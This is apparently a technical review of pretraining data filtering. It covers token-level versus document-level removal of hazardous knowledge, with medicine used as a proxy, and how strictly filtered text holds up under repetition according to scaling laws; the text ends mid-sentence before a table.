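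Researchers have known about this risk for years. O'Brien et al. cite three 2021 studies on cultural bias in content moderation, by Welbl et al., Dodge et al. and Xu et al. Xu et al. titled their paper *Detoxifying language models risks marginalizing minority voices*. These studies are old, so their results may not apply to current scorers. Stranisci and Hardmeier returned to the subject in 2025 with a survey of the filters that developers use to reduce harm. Neither weapons experiment reports false alarms by dialect or group, although their filters targeted scientific content rather than insults.

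### What developers disclose

By the time *Deep Ignorance* first came out in 2025, several leading developers had said they filtered pretraining data for harmful content. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what or how much they removed, or how they tested the result. EleutherAI attributes this secrecy to commercial competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but, as a precaution, withheld the documents that the filter had removed.

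The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers an open-weight model that the company Reflection released in 2026. It lists the kinds of material that the developers removed in safety filtering, but it too gives no threshold, share removed or error rates. It says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that Beam's training data had no dedicated filter for weapons-related biology.

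The same report gives much more detail about quality filtering. It explains how successive filters reduced 111 trillion tokens of web text, excluding non-English text, to 9.7 trillion. It gives a minimum average confidence of 0.8 for text recognised from scanned documents, and it reports that the filter for blank pages has a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5%. Comparable figures for the safety filters would let outsiders judge how much harmful text they missed and how much harmless text they removed.

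## What changes when single tokens are filtered instead of whole documents?

Token-level filtering removes the hazardous words in a document from the training signal and keeps the rest of the text. In the main study of the method, it suppressed medical knowledge with less damage to biology knowledge than document filtering caused. The study's models were small, though, and a later test by another group found a smaller advantage.

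Filtering single tokens can help because harmful and harmless text often appear in the same document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, looked for medical text in FineWeb-Edu. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical. A document filter therefore discards about as much harmless text as medical text, and it still leaves medical sentences in the documents it keeps. Rathi and Radford note that even small amounts of text can matter, since GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English pages.

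### Masking a token or removing it

The scorer gives each token a probability of belonging to the forget domain. A threshold then turns this probability into a weight mᵢ, which is 0 for a forget token and 1 for any other. The training objective for a document of n tokens becomes:

L(x) = m₁ log p(x₁) + m₂ log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + mₙ log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If every weight is 1, this is standard pretraining. If some weights are 0 and nothing else changes, the method is called *loss masking*. The forget tokens stay in the model's context, but the model is not trained to predict them. *Removal* also replaces each forget token with a placeholder, so the original token never appears in the context.

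If the scorer flags "quinine for malaria" in the sentence "The ship's doctor gave him quinine for malaria, and by Friday he was back on deck", loss masking means the model isn't trained to predict those three words, but it still uses them to predict the rest of the sentence. It could therefore still learn that people who take quinine tend to recover. Removing the words prevents this, but the model then trains on an incomplete sentence.

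### Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Rathi and Radford couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the forget domain and biology as the part of the retain domain closest to it. Medicine included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not public health, psychiatry or pregnancy. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, each with the compute-optimal amount of text for its size. Ordinary FineWeb contained too little medicine for the test, since even 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on it did poorly on medical questions.

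Most experiments used the threshold at which the classifier had its highest F1 on held-out web text. The comparison of token and document filtering instead used thresholds based on the share of tokens removed, from 3% to 50%, with a 521-million-parameter model trained at each setting. Among models with equal loss on medical articles, the token-filtered ones had lower loss on biology articles. This comparison is more informative than one at a single threshold, where one filter might simply be stricter than the other.

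Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Under compute-optimal training, compute grows roughly with the square of model size. So the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model did about as well as one with 22 million.

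The exact figure of 7,000 deserves little weight. The smallest model in the main series used roughly 900 times less compute than the largest, so Rathi and Radford probably had to extend the trend beyond the unfiltered models they had trained. (They also list settings for a 13-million-parameter model, but mention it only as the basis for a classifier.) The test text may also favour token filtering. They removed non-medical tokens from the medical articles with the same procedure that produced the filter's training labels, so the test concentrates on the kind of token the filter was built to find. Neither problem is likely to eliminate the gap between 7,000 and 30.

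In models of up to 521 million parameters, loss masking was about ten times less effective when filtering started 40% of the way through training.

### Answering questions and relearning medicine

Loss on medical text is a slightly unfair measure, because loss masking directly stops the model from being trained to predict such text. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects.

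The models also answered common health questions without answer options, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. According to the paper's text, token filtering made answers 10 times less likely to be correct, while the chart's caption gives a factor of up to 20. Asked how adults get botulism, the loss-masked model blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. The document-filtered model did mention contaminated food, but it named the wrong microbes.

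Rathi and Radford tested how easily the knowledge could be restored by finetuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of text from the domain to be forgotten. At the largest model size, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many. Restoring the knowledge therefore took almost nine times as much text after token removal as after document filtering.

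### A second test finds a smaller advantage

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) came closest to an independent replication in *DETER*. They trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on the same dataset, again with medicine as the forget domain. Their document filter removed documents from most to least medical until 20% of all tokens were gone. Their token filter replaced 15% of tokens with placeholders, or 20% for the largest model. The table gives the increase in loss on the correct answers to medical and biology questions, relative to no filtering. The last column compares how much medical text each filtered model needed to match the unfiltered one.

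| Model size | Medical loss: documents / tokens | Biology loss: documents / tokens | Text needed to relearn: tokens ÷ documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | +1.39 / +2.39 | +0.49 / +0.80 | 1.26 |
| 224M | +1.24 / +2.47 | +0.30 / +0.61 | 1.51 |
| 521M | +1.37 / +2.61 | +0.40 / +0.72 | 1.50 |
| 1,030M | +1.27 / +3.04 | +0.44 / +1.01 | 2.16 |

Token filtering raised both medical and biology loss about twice as much as document filtering did, so on these numbers it looks stronger but not more selective. This doesn't refute the earlier result, which compared models at equal medical loss. A document filter strict enough to match the token filter's medical loss might have raised biology loss even more, but Glarou and Jaggi don't report one.

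The protection against relearning was weaker, with a ratio of 2.16 instead of almost nine. Model size may explain some of the difference, since the ratio tended to grow with size and the earlier study's largest model was nearly twice as big. The quality of the document classifier probably doesn't explain it, because Glarou and Jaggi's had an F1 of 0.78, against 0.94 in the earlier study, which should have made document filtering look worse. Even their largest token-filtered model caught up after about 230,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels.

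Glarou and Jaggi also compared tokens with whole documents in their own method, which adds occasional training steps that make the removed medical documents less probable. When they applied these steps only to the medical tokens in those documents, performance on biology generally fell a little less, but medicine became easier to relearn. They suspect that errors in the token labels are partly responsible.

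### Where token labels come from

Language models can label a document for a few cents or less, but labelling every token in it is harder. To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into features that each respond to a particular kind of text. Theirs split the activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, into about 16,000 features. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another classified each description as medical or not. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical ones.

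A token is labelled medical if at least two medical features activate on it at four or more standard deviations above the mean. Requiring two features reduces the errors caused by a feature with a misleading description. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature activates at all, and this step repeats until nothing changes. This allows the whole phrase "insert the catheter" to be labelled, not only its last word. Rathi and Radford chose these settings mostly by looking at the results, so the labels already depend on a rough threshold before the developer sets one for the filter.

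They used the large model only to label a sample, then trained a much smaller classifier on it, as Penedo and colleagues had done for FineWeb-Edu. The training data contained 8.2 million tokens from 128,000 documents, and half of the tokens were medical. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left, because the words on either side of "virus" can show whether it refers to a disease or a computer program. A simple linear classifier then scores each token from both models' internal representations.

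An early version of Rathi and Radford's token classifier, with 122 million parameters in total, had an F1 of 0.88 on web text, and the final version reached 0.89. ModernBERT-Large, the general-purpose model that O'Brien and colleagues adapted for their document filter, scored 0.81 despite being three times the size of the early version. When Rathi and Radford made each classifier flag exactly 20% of tokens, the better classifiers also made better filters. But F1 scores for tokens and documents aren't comparable. Their document classifier had an F1 of 0.94 but made a worse filter than the token classifier, because a correctly flagged document can still be half harmless.

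The sparse autoencoder may not be necessary. In another test, a language model labelled entire sentences or documents, and each token took the label of its sentence or document. Many of these labels were wrong, since every "the" in a medical article counted as medical. Yet classifiers trained on them were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens, and the resulting filters were only marginally less effective, though that gap widened with model size.

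The errors probably do little harm because they are spread evenly. "The" is about as common in harmless documents as in medical ones, so a simple classifier is unlikely to flag it, whereas "catheter" appears almost only in medical text. This is useful for domains where a small model has too few relevant features to label tokens directly. Token classifiers could also improve on a poor source of labels. When Rathi and Radford trained a strong token classifier on labels from a much weaker one, it outperformed the weaker one. With document labels, it did consistently worse.

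### Wrong labels and a lower threshold

Filtering is very sensitive to errors in the labels that it finally uses. Rathi and Radford tested this by flipping some of their best classifier's labels at random, in both directions. If the classifier is right with probability a and each label flips with probability r, the error rate is:

error = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

The classifier agreed with the original token labels 89% of the time, so its error rate was 11% before any labels were flipped. Randomly flipping 5% of the labels raises it to about 15%. Even small increases above 11% made the filter much less effective, while each further increase mattered less. But random flips may be a poor guide to real mistakes, because a real classifier might miss nearly everything about one disease and almost nothing about another.

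Their remedy for an unreliable classifier is to lower the threshold until it catches almost all the medical tokens, even though it then discards a lot of harmless ones. An invented pool of 100 billion tokens, 15 billion of them medical, shows the idea:

| | Moderate threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of medical tokens caught | 90% | 99.5% |
| Share of harmless tokens lost | 2% | 40% |
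| Medical tokens left | 1.5 billion | 0.075 billion |
| Harmless tokens left | 83.3 billion | 51 billion |

Lowering the threshold leaves a twentieth as much medical text but more than half of the harmless text. A large enough model might then learn the harmless subjects from what remains but have too little medical text to learn much medicine.

Rathi and Radford tested token filtering with loss masking in models of up to 521 million parameters. As the models grew, stricter filtering brought them closer to the goal of high loss on medical text and low loss elsewhere. Filtering also raised loss on the retained subjects, and the increase was larger when the filter removed more tokens, so a developer who can't train a larger model to compensate gets one that is worse on those subjects.

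The experiment used the best classifier at every threshold, so it doesn't directly show that a low threshold can make up for a bad classifier. Because false alarms tend to cluster in neighbouring subjects, a larger model might have far less biology left to learn from than one would expect from the overall share.

### Can a filtered model learn to refuse?

The botulism answer shows that a model without medical knowledge may still answer medical questions, but badly. A developer would usually prefer a refusal. Earlier work on toxicity gave some reason to worry, since models that had seen less toxic text were worse at recognising it.

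Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer general requests normally, then tested them on new examples of both. The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more general requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned the distinction. But it seldom refused general requests when the models had to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence, so the failure depended partly on the form of the refusal.

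Rathi and Radford think refusal training mainly taught the models to distinguish tokens they had trained on from tokens they had not. This is easier than recognising toxicity, because toxic text consists mostly of words that also appear elsewhere in the training data. The explanation also fits the weaker result for loss masking, since a loss-masked model still receives the medical words as input during training.

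A model that can tell filtered subjects from the text it was trained on may still struggle to tell two filtered subjects apart. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of their 61-million-parameter models to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. The classifiers performed substantially worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered one, although distinguishing either subject from non-medical text worked about equally well for all the models. A developer who filtered out both subjects would therefore struggle to make the model refuse questions about one but discuss the other.

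The refusal test also doesn't measure how models handle subjects just outside the forget domain, because its harmless requests were general instructions, not biology questions. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, studied refusals closer to that domain's boundary. They continued training existing models on text in which a special token marked hazardous sentences, but didn't test token filtering. They then taught a 14-billion-parameter model both to refuse hazardous biology questions and to answer them when the special token was present, varying the share of correct answers it learned.

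The versions that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing ordinary virology ones (correlation 0.54 over 24 runs). The two results are compatible. A model may be able to recognise a whole missing subject from unfamiliar words alone, but it seems to need some knowledge of both dangerous and ordinary virology to tell them apart.

### From medicine to weapons and larger models

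Medicine is fairly easy to filter because its vocabulary is large and distinctive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge better than narrower behaviours. Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents may not help when the same words teach both a harmful and a useful skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems, and leaves open whether filtering can separate the two.

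The classifier also identifies tokens about medicine, which aren't necessarily the tokens that make a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the classifier could miss some influential text because it contains no obvious medical knowledge. Filtering by each token's measured influence on the model might catch this text, but they leave that to future work.

They also warn that the trend with model size could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a handful that a search tool puts in its prompt. They call for tests on models above 7 billion parameters, about four times the size of their largest. In its review of earlier work, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats whether the result carries over to models trained on biological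 data instead of ordinary text as an open question.

Labels may become a problem at larger scale too. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained. A developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data, and no one knows how good the labels would need to be in that case.

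## How often can filtered data be repeated?

A model can train on the same text about four times and end up almost as good as one trained for as long on fresh text. Well-filtered text can be repeated more times. In two recent studies, seven to ten epochs of strictly filtered text gave a better model than one pass over a larger, less filtered set. The limit depends on the size of the model, the quality of the text and how strongly training discourages memorisation.

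### What repetition does

A model learns only part of what it could from a document on the first pass. The next few passes make it better at predicting text it has never seen, but each pass leaves less to learn, and the model increasingly memorises the exact wording. Its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on unseen text levels off and eventually rises, which is called *overfitting*.

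In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of repeating data in more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. Most later work starts from this study. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss on unseen text only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. Far more repetition damaged performance, and in some runs, including ones with 44 epochs, the loss started rising midway through training.

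Repeated text can still improve a model even when it is worth much less than fresh text. When Muennighoff and colleagues had only 100 million tokens, a model with 146 million parameters did best after 59 epochs. A developer who has run out of text might therefore accept far more than four epochs. But a developer who uses a quality filter can usually train on the documents it rejected, so repeating the filtered text makes sense only if it improves the model more than that fresh, lower-quality text would.

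### A formula for the value of repeated text

Suppose a filter leaves U tokens, and the model makes R further passes over them after the first, so R is the number of epochs minus one. Muennighoff and colleagues assume that each pass is worth less than the previous one by a fixed fraction δ. The total value of all the passes is:

D_eff = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

D_eff is the *effective unique data*, the number of fresh tokens that would teach the model as much in a single pass. The terms after the first U form a geometric series, so the sum becomes:

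D_eff = U + U × [(1 − δ) / δ] × [1 − (1 − δ)^R]

Now let R* stand for (1 − δ) / δ. If δ is small, R* is close to 1/δ, and 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/R*). Putting both into the sum gives the published formula:

D_eff = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted R* to 182 training runs and got 15.39, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four epochs (R = 3) are worth 3.73 epochs of fresh text, or 93% of the full value, and sixteen are worth 10.6, or 66%. The total value never exceeds 16.4 × U, however often a developer repeats the text.

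To predict the loss, they put D_eff into the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula based on the number of parameters and the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.87 + 521 / N_eff^0.353 + 1488 / D_eff^0.353

No model can get below 1.87. N_eff, the effective number of parameters, equals the actual number as long as the model has at most about one parameter for every 20 unique tokens. Beyond that, extra parameters lose value in the same way as repeated tokens, but faster, with a constant of 5.31 instead of 15.39.

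### A strict filter against a loose one

A hypothetical developer has a pool of 200 billion tokens and a training budget of the same size. Training would take eight epochs with a strict filter that keeps an eighth of the pool, or two with a loose filter that keeps half.

| | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens kept (U) | 25 billion | 100 billion |
| Epochs | 8 | 2 |
| Effective unique data | 166 billion | 197 billion |
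| Predicted loss, 1 billion parameters | 2.384 | 2.374 |
| Predicted loss, 10 billion parameters | 2.218 | 2.182 |

For the strict filter, the calculation is 25 + 25 × 15.39 × (1 − e^(−7/15.39)) ≈ 166. Repetition makes the token budget worth about a sixth less than the same number of unique tokens, but this raises the smaller model's loss by only 0.4% compared with the loose filter. The increase is almost four times as large for the larger model, because 25 billion unique tokens are too few for 10 billion parameters.

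The strict filter does worse in both cases because the formula treats all kept text as equally good, even though the purpose of filtering is to keep better text. The two filters would tie if each token of strictly filtered text were worth 19% more than a token of loosely filtered text for the smaller model, and about twice as much for the larger one. Gains of that size are plausible, since Seto and colleagues' French model trained on filtered data needed only a fifth of the training to match one trained on unfiltered data.

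### When more epochs make the model worse

The 2023 formula also cannot represent overfitting, because it predicts that more epochs always lower the loss, if only by a tiny amount. When fitting it, Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the runs in which repetition hurt, reasoning that a developer can stop training when the loss levels off.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that the formula predicts too low a loss when there are many repeats, especially for models that are large relative to their data. They trained hundreds of models of up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. Their own law counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh, then adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version, the penalty is:

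penalty = P × R × N / U

N is the number of parameters and P is a constant fitted to the training runs. A stricter filter raises this penalty because it reduces U and, at a fixed budget, increases R. In the example above, the strict filter's penalty would be 28 times the loose filter's. In a fuller version of the law, each extra epoch does more harm than the last.

The two laws lead to different advice. The 2023 study recommends spending extra compute on both more epochs and more parameters, with the number of epochs growing slightly faster. For 500 million unique tokens and the same compute budget, its law predicts that the best choice is 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the newer law predicts 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the one trained for three epochs predicted unseen text better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against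 19.3.

Neither law includes quality, so neither can say whether a strict filter is worth the repetition. That takes experiments with text of different quality.

### Strictly filtered text against a larger set

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared a version of RefinedWeb, a web dataset built with fairly loose rules, with the main DCLM dataset, which keeps only the top 10% of those documents. At several compute budgets, training for ten epochs on a sample of the DCLM text beat training for one epoch on ten times as much RefinedWeb text. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, which for DCLM meant ten epochs on about 25 billion tokens.

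Ten epochs on the same text are worth 7.8 epochs of fresh text under the data part of the 2023 formula. The DCLM text therefore had to be at least 28% more valuable per token to give better results, and probably more, because the model was large for that amount of text.

This result held only when Fang and colleagues adjusted the training settings to suit the repetition. Models with many tokens per parameter could repeat the DCLM text more often before they fell behind models trained on a single pass over RefinedWeb. The better dataset's returns diminished with repetition about as fast as those of the worse datasets, but it started from a higher level.

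Ten epochs may also repeat some text more than ten times, because web datasets contain many near-duplicate pages. The share of near-duplicates grows with the size of the sample. Fang and colleagues found that they made up 33% of a DCLM dataset built from a small part of the crawl and 83% of one built from twenty times as much. The samples in their ten-epoch runs probably contained few near-duplicates, but in ten epochs over the full dataset, a popular page could appear far more than ten times.

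### Seven epochs of German text

English has so much web text that many developers can avoid repeating any of it. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, studied German, where strict filtering leaves too little text to train on without repetition. They applied three classifiers to the German part of FineWeb2 to identify documents that were coherent, informative and educational. About 5% of the documents passed all three, leaving a "dense core" of 28 billion tokens.

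Models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters were trained on either the dense core or a random sample of the German text. The random sample was large enough that training on it never repeated any text.

| Model size | Training text | Token budget | Epochs | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | Random | 100 billion | 1 | 34.35 |
| 350 million | Dense core | 100 billion | 3.6 | 39.24 |
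| 350 million | Dense core | 200 billion | 7.2 | 40.16 |
| 1 billion | Dense core | 200 billion | 7.2 | 44.05 |

At 200 billion tokens, the smaller dense-core model was still well ahead of the one trained on continually fresh random text. After further training to follow instructions, the dense-core model answered 19.7% of test questions correctly, compared with 11.2% for the other model.

The larger model gained 2.08 points when its training on the dense core went from 100 to 200 billion tokens, more than twice the smaller model's gain. Aynetdinov and colleagues suggest that larger models can get more out of repeated text. This is compatible with the finding that larger models overfit sooner, because at seven epochs, with 28 unique tokens per parameter, the larger model had probably not reached the point where overfitting sets in. Larger models also tend to benefit more from extra training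 of any kind, and there was no run with 200 billion tokens of fresh dense text to show how much repetition reduced the gain.

The gain also varied by test. On two of the six tests, including LAMBADA, the smaller model did no better after 7.2 epochs than after 3.6. The biggest advantage over random text was on easy school science questions, which are close to what the educational filter selects for.

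Part of the advantage may come from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Each dataset had its own, and the one for the dense core used fewer tokens per word. As a result, 100 billion tokens contained about 13% more words of dense text than of random text.

Repeating data doesn't make up for a poor filter. Aynetdinov and colleagues also trained a model for 4.8 epochs on German text that another group had selected with weaker classifiers. That model scored 33.14, lower than the model trained on random text.

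### How weight decay helps

The adjustment Fang and colleagues needed was stronger *weight decay*, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. Anything the model has learned fades unless the training text keeps reinforcing it. The model therefore keeps patterns that occur in many documents but mostly loses the exact wording of a single one. Methods like this that discourage overfitting are called *regularisation*.

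Fang and colleagues trained their largest model on the DCLM text with three levels of weight decay. The scores are normalised averages over 22 tests:

| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of what the model had lost to ten epochs of repetition. Fang and colleagues suggest multiplying weight decay by roughly the square root of the number of epochs, which would be about 3.2 for ten epochs, but doubling worked better than tripling in this test.

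With less text, the best weight decay is much stronger. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, considered training with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the loss rose when they used too many epochs or too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though they tuned the number of epochs for each size.

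They then tuned weight decay as well. The best values were between 0.8 and 3.2, up to about 30 times the usual value, and larger models needed higher values. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Their largest model did as well as the usual method would have done with about twice as much text.

Even with stronger weight decay, the best number of epochs was 16 for models with 150 and 300 million parameters and 8 for the two larger sizes. Kim and colleagues got better results by averaging the predictions of several models, and it was then best to train each one for about twice as many epochs with half the weight decay. Each model overfits more, but the averaging presumably cancels some of the errors.

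Kim and colleagues probably needed a much larger increase than Fang and colleagues because their 1.4-billion-parameter model had far more room to memorise its data. It had one unique token for every seven parameters, while Fang and colleagues' 12.6-billion-parameter model had two unique tokens per parameter at ten epochs.

In the study by Lovelace and colleagues, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the constant P in their penalty by about 70%. By the simple version of their law, a model could then repeat its text roughly three times as often for the same penalty. But strong weight decay also has a drawback, so it only helps in long training runs.

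Stronger weight decay also doesn't help in every kind of training. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics, repeating the text raised the model's average score from 34.5 to 35.8, but stronger weight decay didn't improve the score.

### Repeating the best documents more often

*FineWeb2* sets the number of copies for whole groups of documents, but a developer can also set it for each document, giving more copies to documents with higher quality scores.

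Fang and colleagues tested repetition with 7-billion-parameter models and a budget of 138 billion tokens. When they could choose from all 3.8 trillion tokens of the DCLM dataset, there was so much good text that repetition had no benefit. The best method, taking one copy of each top-ranked document, scored 46.1, while allowing up to four copies of the best ones scored 46.0.

They then made text scarce by cutting the dataset to 280 billion tokens, most of them near-duplicates. Using this text as it was gave a score of 34.1. Spreading the budget over as many different documents as possible, which meant about three copies of each, gave 40.4. Letting the number of copies rise with the quality score, up to five, gave 41.2. The difference between the last two scores is small enough to be noise, but controlling the number of copies clearly helped.

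Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, went further and built quality into a scaling law. They sorted web text into six bands by quality score and trained models on different mixtures of the bands. Each band contributes this much "information" to the total:

information = f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K))

Here f is the value of a token in that band, M is the number of unique tokens from it and K is the token budget. R is the average number of times the model sees each token, including the first pass, which R excluded in the earlier formulas. The constant λ depends on model size and sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. A developer can use the formula to compare a tenth pass over excellent text with a first pass over mediocre text, which isn't possible with the 2023 law.

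Liu and colleagues compared two models with 850 million parameters, one that saw the top 5% of the text about 16 times and one that saw it about 10 times. The two did about equally well early on, but the one with more repetition improved more slowly later and finished worse. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, they used the formula to search for the best mixture. The mixture they found drew half its tokens from the top 5% of the text and nearly all the rest from the next 15%. If the token budget equalled the size of the pool, as in most of their runs, this meant about ten passes over the top band and three over the next. This mixture beat four others they tried.

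An extremely strict cut-off can leave so little text that it is repeated too often. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compares the top 1% of text by quality with the text between the 90th and 99th percentiles. After 30 billion tokens of training, the loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the wider band, and the study attributes the gap to repetition. Repeating a small part of the data many times can also harm the model as a whole. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times made the model significantly worse.

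### Small trials can hide the problem

A strict cut-off may require no repetition in a short trial run but a lot in the full run, as with FineWeb-Edu. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that the two runs then differ in repetition as well as size, so the best data mixture in the trial may not be the best in the full run.

The obvious remedy is to shrink the filtered set along with the budget. In the invented example above, the strict filter led to eight epochs in the full run, so a trial of 10 billion tokens would repeat 1.25 billion filtered tokens eight times. The ratio of tokens to parameters should also stay the same. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) recommends this kind of trial for Wikipedia and for text about code, mathematics and medicine. It finds that the best number of repeats hardly changes with the share of unique high-quality tokens in the data,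 so a developer can find a fairly safe number with a small model.

### Text filtered for safety

None of these studies tests whether repetition has different effects on text that has passed a safety filter. They measure loss or general capability. Aynetdinov and colleagues say they didn't test their models for toxicity or bias, and they warn that repeated exposure might strengthen biases in educational text. Korbak and colleagues did repeat text filtered for toxicity, probably about four times, but they didn't vary the number of epochs for the same filter.

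Most safety filters remove so little text that repeating the remainder to make up for it should barely reduce capability. If a filter removes 10% of the pool, a developer needs only 1.11 epochs on the remaining text to match the original amount of training data. By the 2023 formula, those epochs are worth more than 99.9% of the same amount of fresh text.

Harmful text that a safety filter misses is a bigger concern if the developer also applies a strict quality filter and repeats what is left. Suppose 1,000 documents, each containing someone's phone number, get through the safety filter, and the quality filter then keeps a tenth of all documents, including 100 of these. Over ten epochs, the model trains on each of the 100 ten times. That is the same total exposure as one pass over all 1,000, but the model is more likely to memorise the repeated numbers. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work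 in which removing duplicates reduced both memorisation and privacy risks, so repetition may well increase both.

Repeating data could instead leave a model with less general knowledge of a harmful subject, since ten passes over one document probably teach less than one pass over ten different documents. To test this, researchers would have to keep the safety filter fixed, vary the number of epochs, and measure harmful output and memorised personal data as well as loss.

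## Should the threshold loosen as models and compute grow?

The threshold should probably loosen as models and compute grow, if the filter is meant to improve capability. Larger models seem to learn more from mediocre text, and long training runs repeat a small, strictly filtered set until it stops helping much. How fast the threshold should loosen is much less certain. The boldest claim, that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all, comes from small experiments and a very long extrapolation.

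### Good data wears out

The argument began with models of images and text. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) argued that a developer can't choose a filter without knowing how long training will last. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. A popular filter at the time kept only pairs whose captions closely matched their images, about 10% of the pool.

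After training on 128 million pairs, repeats included, the filtered model was ahead of the unfiltered one by an average of 7.5 percentage points over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million pairs, the unfiltered model was better. By then the filtered model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the unfiltered model.

To predict such reversals, Goyal and colleagues used a common formula in which error falls as a model sees more examples:

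error = a × n^b + d

Here n is the number of examples seen, and a and d are constants. The exponent b is negative, and error falls faster when b is further below zero. They assumed that b shrinks by half every τ passes over the same data, so on pass k + 1 it is:

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

The best tenth of the pool started at −0.18 and the fourth-best tenth at −0.10. After four passes over the best tenth, a fifth helped less than a first pass over the fourth-best tenth.

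The lowest-quality groups had the shortest half-lives, so good data didn't wear out faster than bad data when both were repeated equally. The strict filter did worse because it left less data, which the model had to repeat more. For accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, the best share of the pool to keep according to the fitted curves was 10% for budgets up to 100 million pairs, 20% up to 350 million, and 30% beyond that.

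These numbers don't carry over to text. CLIP training compares each image with many captions, so doubling the pool quadruples the possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that the reversal might come much later with a larger pool. CLIP models also commonly train for 30 to 40 epochs, far more than most language models.

### Lighter filters can win without repetition

In language models, the best keep rate can change with scale even when no text repeats. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests this with benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which ranks web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard benchmarks and keeps the top share of tokens. The study compares keep rates of 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% on Nemotron-CC, a lightly filtered web dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them rewritten by language models.

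For each dataset, the researchers trained 53 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters on up to 152 billion tokens. Even the top 3% of Nemotron-CC contains about 189 billion tokens, so no run had to repeat text. They then fitted curves to predict accuracy when model size and training length are balanced for the best use of compute. They estimated compute, in arithmetic operations, as 6 × parameters × tokens.

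Keeping 3% worked best at small budgets, but lighter filters overtook it as compute grew. The researchers summarised the trend in a formula, where C is compute in operations:

best keep rate (%) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

They found a slower trend in DCLM-RefinedWeb, a pool of 24 trillion tokens, with an exponent of 0.14. The last two columns here come from putting numbers into the two formulas:

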